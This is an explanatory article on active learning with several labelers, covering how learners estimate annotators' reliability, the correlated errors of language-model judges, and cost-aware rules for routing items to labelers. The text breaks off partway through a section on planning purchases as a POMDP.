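# Choosing which labeler to ask in multi-annotator active learning

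## Several labelers, one learner, and the choice of whom to ask

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the model chooses the examples it learns from. It applies mostly to supervised learning, where a model learns to sort items (images, texts, pairs of chatbot replies) into categories from examples already labeled with their categories. Labels are usually much scarcer than unlabeled items. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long. Picking out gene and disease names in biomedical text usually takes a biologist with a doctorate. When labels cost money, it makes sense to buy the ones that improve the model most.

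In practice, the labels used in active learning come from hired crowds, panels of specialists and other AI models. These sources differ in skill, price and the mistakes they make, though much of the research has treated them as a single reliable authority. The literature calls them annotators, oracles, workers, experts or teachers. Here, a labeler is any person or model that answers a labeling question, and the learner is the system that chooses the questions and trains on the answers. When several labelers are available, the learner must choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

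### One labeler who is always right

The standard setup starts with a small labeled set and a large pool of unlabeled items. The learner trains a model on the labeled set, scores every item in the pool by how useful its label would be, and buys the label of the item with the highest score. It then adds that item to the labeled set, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the money runs out or a stopping rule applies.

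The simplest score, and a very common one, comes from uncertainty sampling: ask about the item whose label the model is least sure of. Entropy is the usual measure. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for item $x$, the learner picks

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x).$$

The sum is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, an even split gives 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47 and a 99/1 split about 0.08. The formula therefore ranks two-label items by how close the model's split is to even. With three or more labels, the choice of measure can change the ranking. Margin sampling, for example, uses only the gap between the two most likely labels. Settles found that comparisons among such measures had given mixed results. Expected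 error reduction takes more computation, because it retrains the model for each label that each candidate item might have, then picks the item expected to leave the fewest future errors.

Settles illustrates the savings with 400 artificial points drawn from two overlapping clouds. A simple linear classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen points and 90% when trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with uncertainty sampling. The gain on the sports posts is probably the better guide to what a user can expect, since the artificial data was designed to make the effect easy to see.

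Both results assume that the purchased labels are correct. Uncertainty sampling also mostly selects borderline items, which may well be the ones people mislabel.

### Dropping the perfect labeler

*Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) relaxed four assumptions of standard active learning: there is only one labeler, the labeler is never wrong, the labeler always answers, and every answer is free or costs the same. It proposed choosing the labeler and the item jointly, under a budget, and in most of its tests this beat relying on one imperfect labeler. Wray and Zilberstein (2016) noted that the 2008 methods handled the four relaxations separately. Their paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combined them in one problem, where each item-labeler pair has its own probability of a response, probability that the response is correct, and price.

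Researchers have often simulated imperfect labelers with other machine learning models, which doesn't show how accurate real labelers are. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead hired people through the freelance platform Upwork. Ten workers sorted 3,000 news articles by topic, ten sorted 3,000 consumer complaints by financial product, and nine sorted 3,000 film plots by genre. Mean accuracy was 74% on the news, 79% on the complaints and 56% on the films. Individual workers varied around those means by about 20 percentage points on the news and 24 on the films. They declined to label between 3% and 8% of items.

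One further count from the same study bears directly on the choice of labeler. All ten workers were right on 272 of the 3,000 news articles, and all ten were wrong on 89. On the other 2,639, or 88%, what a learner got back depended at least partly on which worker it asked. For the film plots the corresponding share was almost 99%. (Whether a film is a drama or a comedy is partly a matter of judgment, so some of those errors may be defensible readings.)

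Once labelers differ like this, counting labels is no longer a sensible way to measure economy. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, state the goal as a choice among sequences. A sequence $S$ specifies which labeler receives which item at each step. Written with a spending limit, the best sequence is

$$S^* = \arg\min_S \left[\,\mathrm{MC}(\theta_S) + \mathrm{AC}(D_S)\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{AC}(D_S) \le B.$$

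$D_S$ is the set of answers that the sequence collects, $\theta_S$ is the model trained on them, and $B$ is the budget. The misclassification cost, MC, is the expected loss from the mistakes of $\theta_S$. The annotation cost, AC, is the total that the labelers charge. If labeler $m$ charges a flat $\nu_m$ per answer and gives $N_m$ answers, then $\mathrm{AC} = \sum_m \nu_m N_m$.

Adding the two costs requires a common currency. Settles cites work on voicemail that set one cent per second of labeling against ten dollars per misclassified message. At those rates a 30-second message costs 30 cents to label, and the purchase pays for itself only if it prevents 0.03 misclassifications on average. A specialist who charged ten times as much would have to prevent 0.3. Such exchange rates can be hard to justify, as Settles concedes, and a high price is no proof of skill: Herde and colleagues caution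 that expensive labelers are not necessarily more accurate. (Totakura and colleagues built the link in by hand, giving more accurate workers higher prices.)

No learner can solve this problem exactly, because the best sequence of purchases depends on answers that nobody has given yet. Practical methods are therefore greedy and look for the best next purchase. Misclassification cost is also hard to measure. Measuring it takes correct labels, which a learner with fallible labelers lacks, and the items it has bought labels for are a poor test sample because it selected them. Learners therefore optimise a substitute. Wray and Zilberstein, for instance, maximise the expected information from the purchased answers within the budget. This calculation usually relies partly on the learner's own model, so an error in the model can affect which purchases look worthwhile.

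### The loop with several labelers

With more than one labeler, each round has five steps:

1. The learner estimates how likely each labeler is to answer correctly, for instance from items whose correct label it already knows or from agreement among labelers.
2. A routing rule, the rule that decides which labeler receives which item, uses those estimates to make a choice, often together with prices.
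3. The labeler replies, with a right label, a wrong one or a refusal.
4. The learner adds the reply to its data and retrains the model.
5. The learner revises its estimates of the labelers, since a reply is evidence about the person or model that gave it as well as about the item.

Herde and colleagues describe essentially this cycle, with one model of the task and another of the labelers, both trained on the same growing record. The learner may also ask for second and third opinions on an item and record the consensus, a label formed by combining the answers, for instance by majority vote.

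Step 2 can be done sequentially or jointly. A sequential method picks the most useful item first and then the best labeler for it. This takes little computation, and the estimates only have to rank the labelers correctly, but none of the available labelers may be good at that item. A joint method scores item-labeler pairs, for example by multiplying the usefulness of the item by the labeler's chance of being right. Suppose item A has a usefulness of 1.0 but its best labeler is right 55% of the time, while item B has a usefulness of 0.8 and a labeler who is right 95% of the time. A sequential method chooses A. A joint method compares 0.55 with 0.76 and chooses B. The joint method takes more computation because it needs an estimate for every pair, and it is more fragile because a bad estimate of a labeler also distorts the choice of item.

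The same decision arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that trains chatbots on people's comparisons between pairs of replies. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods that choose the comparison and the labeler together. A common model there gives labeler $j$ a rationality parameter $\beta_j$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big).$$

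The left side is the probability that labeler $j$ prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $r$ is the underlying quality of a reply, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The labeler picks at random when $\beta_j = 0$ and almost always picks the better reply when $\beta_j$ is large and positive. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) isolates the choice of labeler by drawing the comparisons at random. Standard RLHF systems do not let the learner choose its labeler, according to *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023). In that paper's test on recommending conferences, a learner that could choose its labelers consistently earned a higher expected reward than one that drew them at random.

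The labeler can also be an AI, which costs much less than a person. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that where people's labels differ, a selection rule must decide whether to ask a human or a language model, and then which human or which model.

Choosing whom to ask does not always help, though. Totakura and colleagues ran eight active learning methods on their workers' answers, and none was best on all three datasets. On the film plots, a method designed to find the best labeler for each item finished last, behind methods that picked labelers at random.

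### Accuracy and the direction of errors

A labeler's accuracy is the probability that the labeler gives the true label, where a true label exists. It is a convenient single number, and it leaves out which mistakes the labeler makes. A confusion matrix keeps that information: for each true label, it gives the probability of each possible answer. Herde and colleagues use the example of someone reading handwritten digits who recognises a 1 with probability 90% and a 7 with probability 70%. If those are the only two digits on offer, the matrix is:

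| True digit | Answers "1" | Answers "7" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This labeler's accuracy depends on the batch. It is 80% when the batch has equal numbers of each digit, 88% when nine images in ten show a 1, and 72% when nine in ten show a 7. The labeler also has a directional error, meaning it errs more often toward one answer than toward another. It is three times as likely to mistake a 7 for a 1 as the reverse, so on the balanced batch 60% of its answers are "1" although only half the images show one. The matrix is still a simplification because a carelessly written 7 is harder to read than a neat one. A fuller model would let the probabilities vary from item to item.

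### When choosing a labeler means choosing an answer

If a second labeler reads both digits correctly 80% of the time, the two labelers are equally accurate on a balanced batch of 200 images, but the first returns "1" about 120 times and the second about 100 times. A routing rule that compares only overall accuracy can't choose between them, so something else will break the tie, perhaps a lower price or closer agreement with the model's current predictions. The tie-breaker then also determines whether 60% or 50% of the recorded labels are "1".

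A learner that can avoid bad labelers may therefore also be able to select the answers it gets. A preferred answer is one that the learner already predicts, can obtain more cheaply, or is rewarded for receiving. Steering is a shift in the recorded labels toward the preferred answer, caused by the learner's choice of whom to ask. When does a rule that seeks out reliable labelers also steer?

Steering requires no intent from the learner or its designers. A routing rule can drop a labeler altogether as a by-product of ordinary optimisation, as Yan, Rosales and colleagues showed in *Active Learning from Crowds* (2011). They split an astronomical dataset into three clusters and simulated three labelers, each 80% accurate on one cluster and 55% accurate on the other two. Their method looked for items near the model's dividing line between the classes and for a labeler likely to be reliable on them.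 After 600 rounds, it had never asked the first labeler, whose cluster lay far from the line.

That was reasonable because the labelers differed in where they were competent, and nothing in the set-up made the first one favor either class. If the first labeler had also been the one most inclined to answer "negative", the same rule would have left those answers out of the record, even though its formula had no term for them.

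A shift toward the model's preferred answer can also be an improvement. If the model's predictions are mostly right, sending items to better labelers will produce more labels that match them, because the predicted answers are true. The recorded labels look much the same when the model is wrong and the routing rule sends items to labelers who share the model's mistake. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about the labelers that does not come from the model's predictions.

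## Estimating how reliable each labeler is

To estimate a labeler's accuracy, a learner has to compare the labeler's answers with a reference it treats as correct. It can use the consensus of several labelers, the predictions of the classifier it is training, or gold items, whose correct labels are known independently of the labelers being tested. Gold items are expensive. Consensus and predictions cost little extra, but either can be wrong, and the learner then lowers its accuracy estimates for labelers who were right.

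### Gold items

If a labeler gets $k$ of $n$ gold items right, the estimated accuracy is $\hat p = k/n$, with an approximate 95% error bar of

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Sixteen right answers out of 20 give 80%, plus or minus about 18 points. The true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from the low sixties to the high nineties. The error bar shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so getting it down to 5 points takes about 246 gold items for each labeler. (Some routing rules use the width of the bar itself to decide whom to try next.)

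Ranking labelers takes fewer gold items than measuring their accuracy, but 20 is still a small sample. If an 80% accurate labeler and a 70% accurate labeler each answer 20 gold items, the less accurate one scores higher about 18% of the time.

Directional errors are even harder to measure, because the gold items have to cover each true label separately. The digit reader described earlier recognises 90% of 1s and 70% of 7s. With ten gold images of each digit, the 20-point gap between those rates has an error bar of about 34 points. A test that gives a rough estimate of someone's overall accuracy may therefore provide almost no information about which label they tend to favour.

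Some tasks have almost no gold items. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) worked on software that classifies suspicious regions in medical scans as malignant or benign. Finding the true label requires a biopsy, which is expensive, invasive, potentially dangerous and sometimes inconclusive. Herde and colleagues describe one workaround, which treats experts as infallible and estimates each crowd worker's confusion matrix by comparing the worker's answers with theirs. If an expert mislabels an item, the method counts that against the workers who labeled it correctly.

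Asking labelers how confident they are takes less effort. Herde and colleagues cite studies in which people judged their own performance reliably, but also a large crowdsourcing study that confirmed the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled labelers make more mistakes and fail to notice them. Self-reports are therefore probably least useful for unskilled labelers, who are the most important to identify.

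### Consensus and expectation-maximisation

The simplest way to use consensus is to score each labeler by how often they agree with the majority, counting all labelers equally. Raykar and colleagues point out that if one expert works alongside several novices who make the same mistake, the majority label will be wrong. Giving the expert's vote more weight would help, but that requires knowing in advance who the expert is, which is what the scores are meant to show.

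Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way around this circularity. Their setting was medical records, in which a patient's "true" response may be unavailable. They looked for the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. To find them, they used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden truth and re-estimating everything that depends on it.

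Let $y_{ij}$ be labeler $j$'s answer on item $i$, and let $\pi^{(j)}_{c,k}$ be the probability that labeler $j$ answers $k$ when the true label is $c$. These probabilities make up the labeler's confusion matrix. Let $r_c$ be the share of items whose true label is $c$, and let $q_i(c)$ be the current probability that item $i$'s true label is $c$.

1. Start from the votes: set $q_i(c)$ to the share of item $i$'s answers that are $c$.
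2. Treat those probabilities as correct and re-estimate the labelers (the M-step):

$$\pi^{(j)}_{c,k} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(c)\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i q_i(c)}, \qquad r_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(c).$$

3. Treat the confusion matrices as correct and re-estimate the labels (the E-step):

$$q_i(c) = \frac{r_c \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{c,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'} r_{c'} \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{c',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

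In the formula for $\pi$, the sums run over the items that labeler $j$ answered, and $\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ equals 1 when the answer was $k$ and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of items. The products run over the labelers who answered item $i$.

Suppose two labels, "0" and "1", are equally common, one labeler is 90% accurate on both, and two others are 60% accurate on both. The accurate labeler answers "1" and the others answer "0". A majority vote records "0". The E-step computes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.072$ for "1" and $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$ for "0", so it gives "1" a probability of 80%. At these accuracies, it would take six of the weaker labelers to outvote the strong one.

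Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure way" to get the estimates they wanted. Raykar and colleagues caution that, although each round never lowers the likelihood of the recorded answers, EM may stop at a local maximum, so it helps to run it from several starting points.

It may seem odd that answers alone can reveal who is right. With two labels, and labelers who are equally accurate on both, simple algebra shows how. If labelers $j$ and $k$ have accuracies $p_j$ and $p_k$ and err independently, they agree with probability $a_{jk} = p_j p_k + (1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which rearranges to

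$$(2p_j - 1)(2p_k - 1) = 2a_{jk} - 1.$$

Three labelers give three such equations in three unknowns, which we can solve without knowing any true labels. Suppose A agrees with B 66% of the time and with C equally often, while B and C agree 58% of the time. The right-hand sides are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. This gives $(2p_A-1)^2 = 0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64$, so A is 90% accurate and B and C are each 70% accurate.

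Both this calculation and the full Dawid-Skene model assume that labelers err independently given the true label, so B getting an item wrong makes C no more or less likely to get it wrong. They also assume that labelers are better than chance on the whole. Without this second assumption, we couldn't distinguish accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% from accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30%, because both produce exactly the same agreement rates. Starting EM from the votes builds in the second assumption.

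The independence assumption fails in ordinary cases. Raykar and colleagues concede that it isn't true in general, since almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer but they disagree about early ones.

### Two labelers who always agree

The failure is worst when labelers share their mistakes. In this example, A is still 90% accurate and B and C are still 70% accurate, but B and C always give the same answer, as two copies of one model would. They therefore always form the majority and score 100% against it. If A's errors are independent of theirs, A gets the lowest score despite being the most accurate, because it matches them only when both sides are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$.

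Dawid and Skene's method also underrates A. The agreement rates are now 66%, 66% and 100%, so $(2p_A-1)^2 = 0.32 \times 0.32 / 1$. This puts A at 66% and the pair at 100%, the same scores as majority vote. These values fit the recorded answers perfectly, so restarting EM from other points can't find a better solution, and collecting more items only narrows the error bars around the wrong estimates.

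With three labelers, the problem can't be detected from their answers. A fourth labeler who errs independently would make it detectable, because four people produce six agreement rates but have only four unknown accuracies, and no set of accuracies would match all six rates. Someone would still have to check the fit, because EM returns the best-fitting values without reporting that they fit badly.

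A routing rule that seeks reliable labelers would send the work to B and C and collect labels that are 70% correct, when 90% was available. If B and C also share a bias toward one answer, the collected labels will have the same bias, and the estimated confusion matrices will show no errors. Gold items work much better here. Twenty of them would give imprecise estimates of accuracy but would still rank A above B about 93% of the time.

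### Language models that err together

No one would knowingly hire the same labeler twice. Language models from different companies look like separate labelers, and several recent studies have measured how separate their errors are. A common summary is the effective number of independent labelers,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. With no correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$. With perfect correlation it equals 1.

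*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The study took the majority of 100 human answers as the correct label for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while a learner that assumes independence would estimate 99.99%.

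Some of those errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on. But a third of the sample came from the items people disagreed on least, and differences in difficulty, measured by this disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

The shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction". Only 16.5% of the items were true contradictions, but 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine models got wrong were "contradiction" answers. A confusion matrix estimated from this panel's consensus would miss that bias wherever the whole panel shared it.

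Kohli calculated from nine models' individual error rates that their majority vote would be about 94% accurate if they erred independently, but it was actually 72% accurate. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

More capable models don't appear to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judgments, the three were 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three models counted as 1.4 independent ones.

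This matters for anyone whose accuracy a learner estimates by agreement with such a panel. The three models' majority vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, so a labeler who was always right would score 93.3%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the majority was right only 68% of the time. There a perfect labeler would score 68%, while the models themselves would average roughly 92% by a calculation from their reported accuracies and error correlation. (The "right" answers in a safety comparison are partly matters of judgment, so perfection is a generous word here.)

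The studies disagree about whether mixing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from one provider (0.40) as between those from different providers (0.42). However, the two papers measured different things. The 2025 study counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which is uninformative when there are only two possible answers because two wrong models always match.

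Mixing strong models with weaker ones reduced the overlap. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Independence makes the reliability estimates more trustworthy, but it doesn't make up for weak labelers in the vote.

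An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of models, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. This is sound advice, but more accurate labelers need a larger set because they make fewer mistakes to compare. A model that is 92% accurate makes about eight mistakes on 100 gold items, which is little evidence for deciding whether two models fail on the same items.

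### Using the classifier as a judge

An active learner often requests only one label per item, so it has no consensus among labelers to consult, but it does have a classifier's prediction for every item. Raykar and colleagues built a model that estimates the classifier and the labelers' error rates together, whereas Dawid and Skene estimated only the error rates and the true labels.

For two labels, 1 and 0, they describe each labeler by two numbers. Sensitivity, $\alpha_j$, is the probability of answering 1 when the true label is 1. Specificity, $\beta_j$, is the probability of answering 0 when the true label is 0. Together they amount to a two-by-two confusion matrix. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of an item's features $x_i$ and turns it into a probability, $p_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i)$, that the true label is 1. This probability replaces the fixed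 share $r_c$ in Dawid and Skene's formula. The E-step becomes

$$\mu_i = \frac{a_i\,p_i}{a_i\,p_i + b_i\,(1-p_i)}, \qquad a_i = \prod_j \alpha_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-y_{ij}}, \qquad b_i = \prod_j \beta_j^{\,1-y_{ij}}(1-\beta_j)^{y_{ij}}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the updated probability that item $i$ has label 1, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of the recorded answers if the true label is 1 or 0. The M-step re-estimates the labelers,

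$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)},$$

and retrains the classifier with the values $\mu_i$ as its training labels. Rewriting $\mu_i$ as log-odds shows what the classifier contributes:

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = w^\top x_i + c + \sum_j y_{ij}\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\right],$$

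where $c$ is the same for every item. The classifier's score goes into the same sum as the labelers' weighted votes, so in effect it is one more labeler, and one that has answered everything.

When each item has only one human answer, the classifier's extra vote can change $\mu_i$ a lot. Suppose a labeler with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% answers 1. If the classifier gave the item a 90% chance of being 1, $\mu_i$ is 0.97, but if it gave 10%, $\mu_i$ is 0.31. The labeler therefore gets nearly full credit in the first case and less than a third in the second for the same answer. With a good classifier, this helps spot careless labelers without collecting a second label per item, but a bad classifier penalises the people who could correct it, and the penalty can then affect which labelers are asked next.

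Raykar and colleagues allow for outside evidence by putting a beta distribution, a standard prior for an unknown probability, on each sensitivity and specificity. In the M-step, a prior on sensitivity with parameters 9 and 3 has the same effect as having already seen the labeler get 8 of 10 positives right. A learner could enter real results on gold items in the same way, so that part of each estimate doesn't depend on the classifier.

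They also admit that a fixed sensitivity is a simplification, since some radiologists are especially good at finding certain kinds of lesion. Yan and colleagues removed it by letting each labeler's chance of being right depend on the item:

$$\eta_j(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w_j^\top x - \gamma_j)}.$$

The weights $w_j$ describe how labeler $j$'s accuracy rises or falls with each feature of the item, and $\gamma_j$ sets the labeler's overall level of accuracy. EM fits these along with the classifier, using only the answers labelers have given. The model still treats labelers as independent, given the item and its true label.

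This more flexible model requires 15 numbers per labeler when items have 14 features, as in the full version of their astronomical dataset, while Raykar's model requires two. Its formula also lets accuracy either rise or fall as a feature increases, but not both, so it can't represent a radiologist who is good with medium-sized lesions and poor with both small and large ones.

More important for steering, the formula gives a labeler the same chance of being right on an item whichever label is true, whereas Raykar's model has separate rates for positives and negatives. The formula can represent a labeler who is weak on a certain kind of item, but not one who leans toward "negative" on borderline items.

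Other methods rely more directly on the classifier. Herde and colleagues describe one that marks each answer true or false by comparing it with a classifier's prediction. It then estimates a labeler's accuracy on a new item from the marks on that labeler's answers to similar items.

### How much accuracy can vary

Each of these methods assumes some limit on how much a labeler's accuracy can vary, and finer distinctions require more data. Herde and colleagues sort these assumptions by what accuracy depends on and, separately, by whether it stays constant over time. The assumptions compare as follows for a task with two labels.

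| Accuracy depends on | Numbers to estimate per labeler | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler only | 1 | Share of gold items answered correctly |
| The labeler and the true label | 2 | Raykar and colleagues |
| The labeler and the item | 1 per feature, plus 1 | Yan and colleagues |
| Any of these, and time | At least 1 more, or a rule for change | Drift, learning or fatigue |

There are compromises between the rows. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2014), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, used a model known as GLAD, in which each labeler has one number for expertise, $\alpha_j$, and each item has one for easiness, $\beta_i$ (both unrelated to the sensitivity and specificity above):

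$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}.$$

A labeler with expertise 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, and 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. A labeler with expertise 0 is guessing, and one with negative expertise is usually wrong.

GLAD accounts for hard items without a long list of weights. But it ranks the labelers in the same order on every item, so it can't represent one radiologist being better with lungs and another with bones. Easy items also provide little information about how good each labeler is. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues with 8 good labelers and 16 bad ones, every labeler was right on all 500 easy tasks, so a learner that tested them on easy gold items would have rated them all perfect. The two groups differed only on the 250 hard tasks, where the good labelers were 95% accurate and the bad ones 54%.

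A labeler's accuracy may also change during the work, improving with practice or falling with fatigue or boredom. One method in the survey by Herde and colleagues models each labeler's accuracy as drifting randomly from step to step, with a known variance that all labelers share. Older evidence therefore counts for less, but the method can't predict that someone will be less accurate at the end of a long day.

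Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tried to anticipate changes in a labeler's accuracy by including mood and fatigue. The study simulated all its labelers, in three batches of 30 with accuracies averaging about 75%, on five datasets ranging from breast cancer diagnosis to images of clothing. Each run lasted up to 1,224 answers, representing two working days of three periods each. A labeler's accuracy rose or fell by 6% for each point their mood differed from its usual level on a ten-point scale. Fatigue set in after 50 answers within the current and previous periods of the day and increased by one level for every 20 more. Each level reduced accuracy by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another.

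Mortágua compared three rules for choosing labelers: one ranked them by past accuracy, one added mood, and one added both mood and fatigue. The rule with mood and fatigue did 36.78% better on correct answers than past accuracy alone when each level lowered performance by 2%, and 42.34% better when each level lowered it by 4%. It came close to a fourth rule, included as a ceiling, that chose labelers using the simulation's own formula for their performance. The trained model's accuracy improved much less, by 2.49% and 3.65%. There was no real gain on the breast cancer data because the model's accuracy was above 95% from the start.

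These results show how much information about mood and fatigue would help a learner that already had it. The rule received each labeler's current mood and used the same fatigue penalties as the simulation. In practice, a learner would have to ask labelers how they felt or infer it from their work. Mortágua found no published figures for how much fatigue reduces accuracy in tasks like these, so the 2% and 4% penalties are assumptions.

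Much of the improvement may also come from spreading the questions across more labelers. A rule that chooses labelers by past accuracy tends to choose the same few people, and anyone who answered all 204 questions in one period would end it at fatigue level 8. None of the four rules rotated through all 30 labelers. If one had, each labeler would have answered about 14 questions in two periods, and nobody would have reached the first fatigue level.

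## Choosing a labeler by accuracy, expertise and price

Once a learner has estimates, it must decide which labeler gets each item. Most routing rules multiply the qualities that make an answer worth buying and divide by its price. The rules differ in which qualities they include, and omitting one can lead to poor choices of labeler.

### Labelers who don't answer, answer wrongly or charge more

Donmez and Carbonell's 2008 paper set up three scenarios. In each, an ordinary labeler competes with one who may not answer, may answer wrongly, or charges a price that varies from item to item. As Wray and Zilberstein restate the three rules, the learner picks the labeler $o$ and item $x$ with the highest utility:

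$$U_1 = \frac{P_r(x,o)\,V(x)}{C_{\text{round}}}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{P_c(x,o)\,V(x)}{C(x,o)}, \qquad U_3 = V(x) - C(x,o).$$

$P_r$ is the probability that the labeler replies, $P_c$ is the probability that a reply is correct, and $C$ is the price. $C_{\text{round}}$ is the total spent so far on trying to get this item labeled, so every unanswered request makes another attempt less attractive. $U_3$ subtracts the price from the value, which only makes sense if both are measured in the same unit.

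The value of an item, $V(x)$, depends on its neighbors as well as on the item itself:

$$V(x) = \sum_{k \in N_x} e^{-\lVert x - x_k\rVert^2}\, H(y_k \mid x_k).$$

$N_x$ is the set of items close to $x$, and $H$ is the model's entropy for each of them. An uncertain item in a dense region therefore scores higher than an equally uncertain outlier, because its label probably applies to nearby items too.

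Sometimes the learner knows $P_r$ and $P_c$ in advance. Wray and Zilberstein give the example of a medical laboratory whose contract states how long results take and how reliable they are. Otherwise the learner spends part of its budget on a discovery phase. It sorts the items into clusters of similar ones, asks the labelers about the items nearest the cluster centers, and trains a classifier on the replies. In Wray and Zilberstein's version, it then sets

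$$P_r(x,o) = \sigma\big(s\,[1-d(x)]\big), \qquad P_c(x,o) = \sigma\big([2\max_y P(y \mid x) - 1]\,[1-d(x)]\big).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest center, scaled between 0 and 1, and $s$ is $+1$ if the labeler answered the question about that center and $-1$ if not. This assumes that someone who ignores one question will probably ignore similar ones, which Wray and Zilberstein admit is a strong assumption.

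These estimates work better as a ranking than as probabilities. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is 0.73 at 1 and 0.27 at $-1$, so the estimated chance of a reply always lies between these values. With two labels, the estimated accuracy lies between 50% and 73%, even for a labeler who is never wrong.

The accuracy formula has a worse problem, because it uses the classifier's confidence instead of correct labels. A labeler who consistently makes the same mistake can produce a very confident classifier. The formula also gives every labeler the same score unless the learner trains a separate classifier on each one's answers.

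Each of the three utilities handles only the defect it was designed for. Wray and Zilberstein built an extreme test with three simulated labelers, here called A, B and C. The last three columns leave out $V(x)$, which is the same for every labeler, and treat each request as the first attempt.

| Labeler | Replies | Correct | Price | $P_r/C$ | $P_c/C$ | $P_r P_c/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
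| B | 50% | 1% | 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on replies and price picks B, who is almost always wrong. One based only on correctness and price picks C, who almost never replies. A rule that subtracts the price ties B and C for first. Only multiplying the probability of a reply by the probability of a correct answer ranks A first. In the experiment, the three original rules chose the bad labelers.

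### Planning several purchases ahead

Wray and Zilberstein use that product to put the items in order, then plan a whole sequence of requests. They treat labeling as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting step by step without seeing the true state of things. The state consists of the number of correct labels so far, $c$, the number of incorrect ones, $i$, and whether the last labeler replied. Each request to a labeler changes the counts as follows:

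$$(c,i) \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} (c+1,\,i) & \text{with probability } P_r P_c,\\ (c,\,i+1) & \text{with probability } P_r(1-P_c),\\ (c,\,i) & \text{with probability } 1-P_r. \end{cases}$$

A labeler who replies 80% of the time and is right in 90% of replies adds a correct label with probability 72% and a wrong one with probability 8%. The reward for asking is

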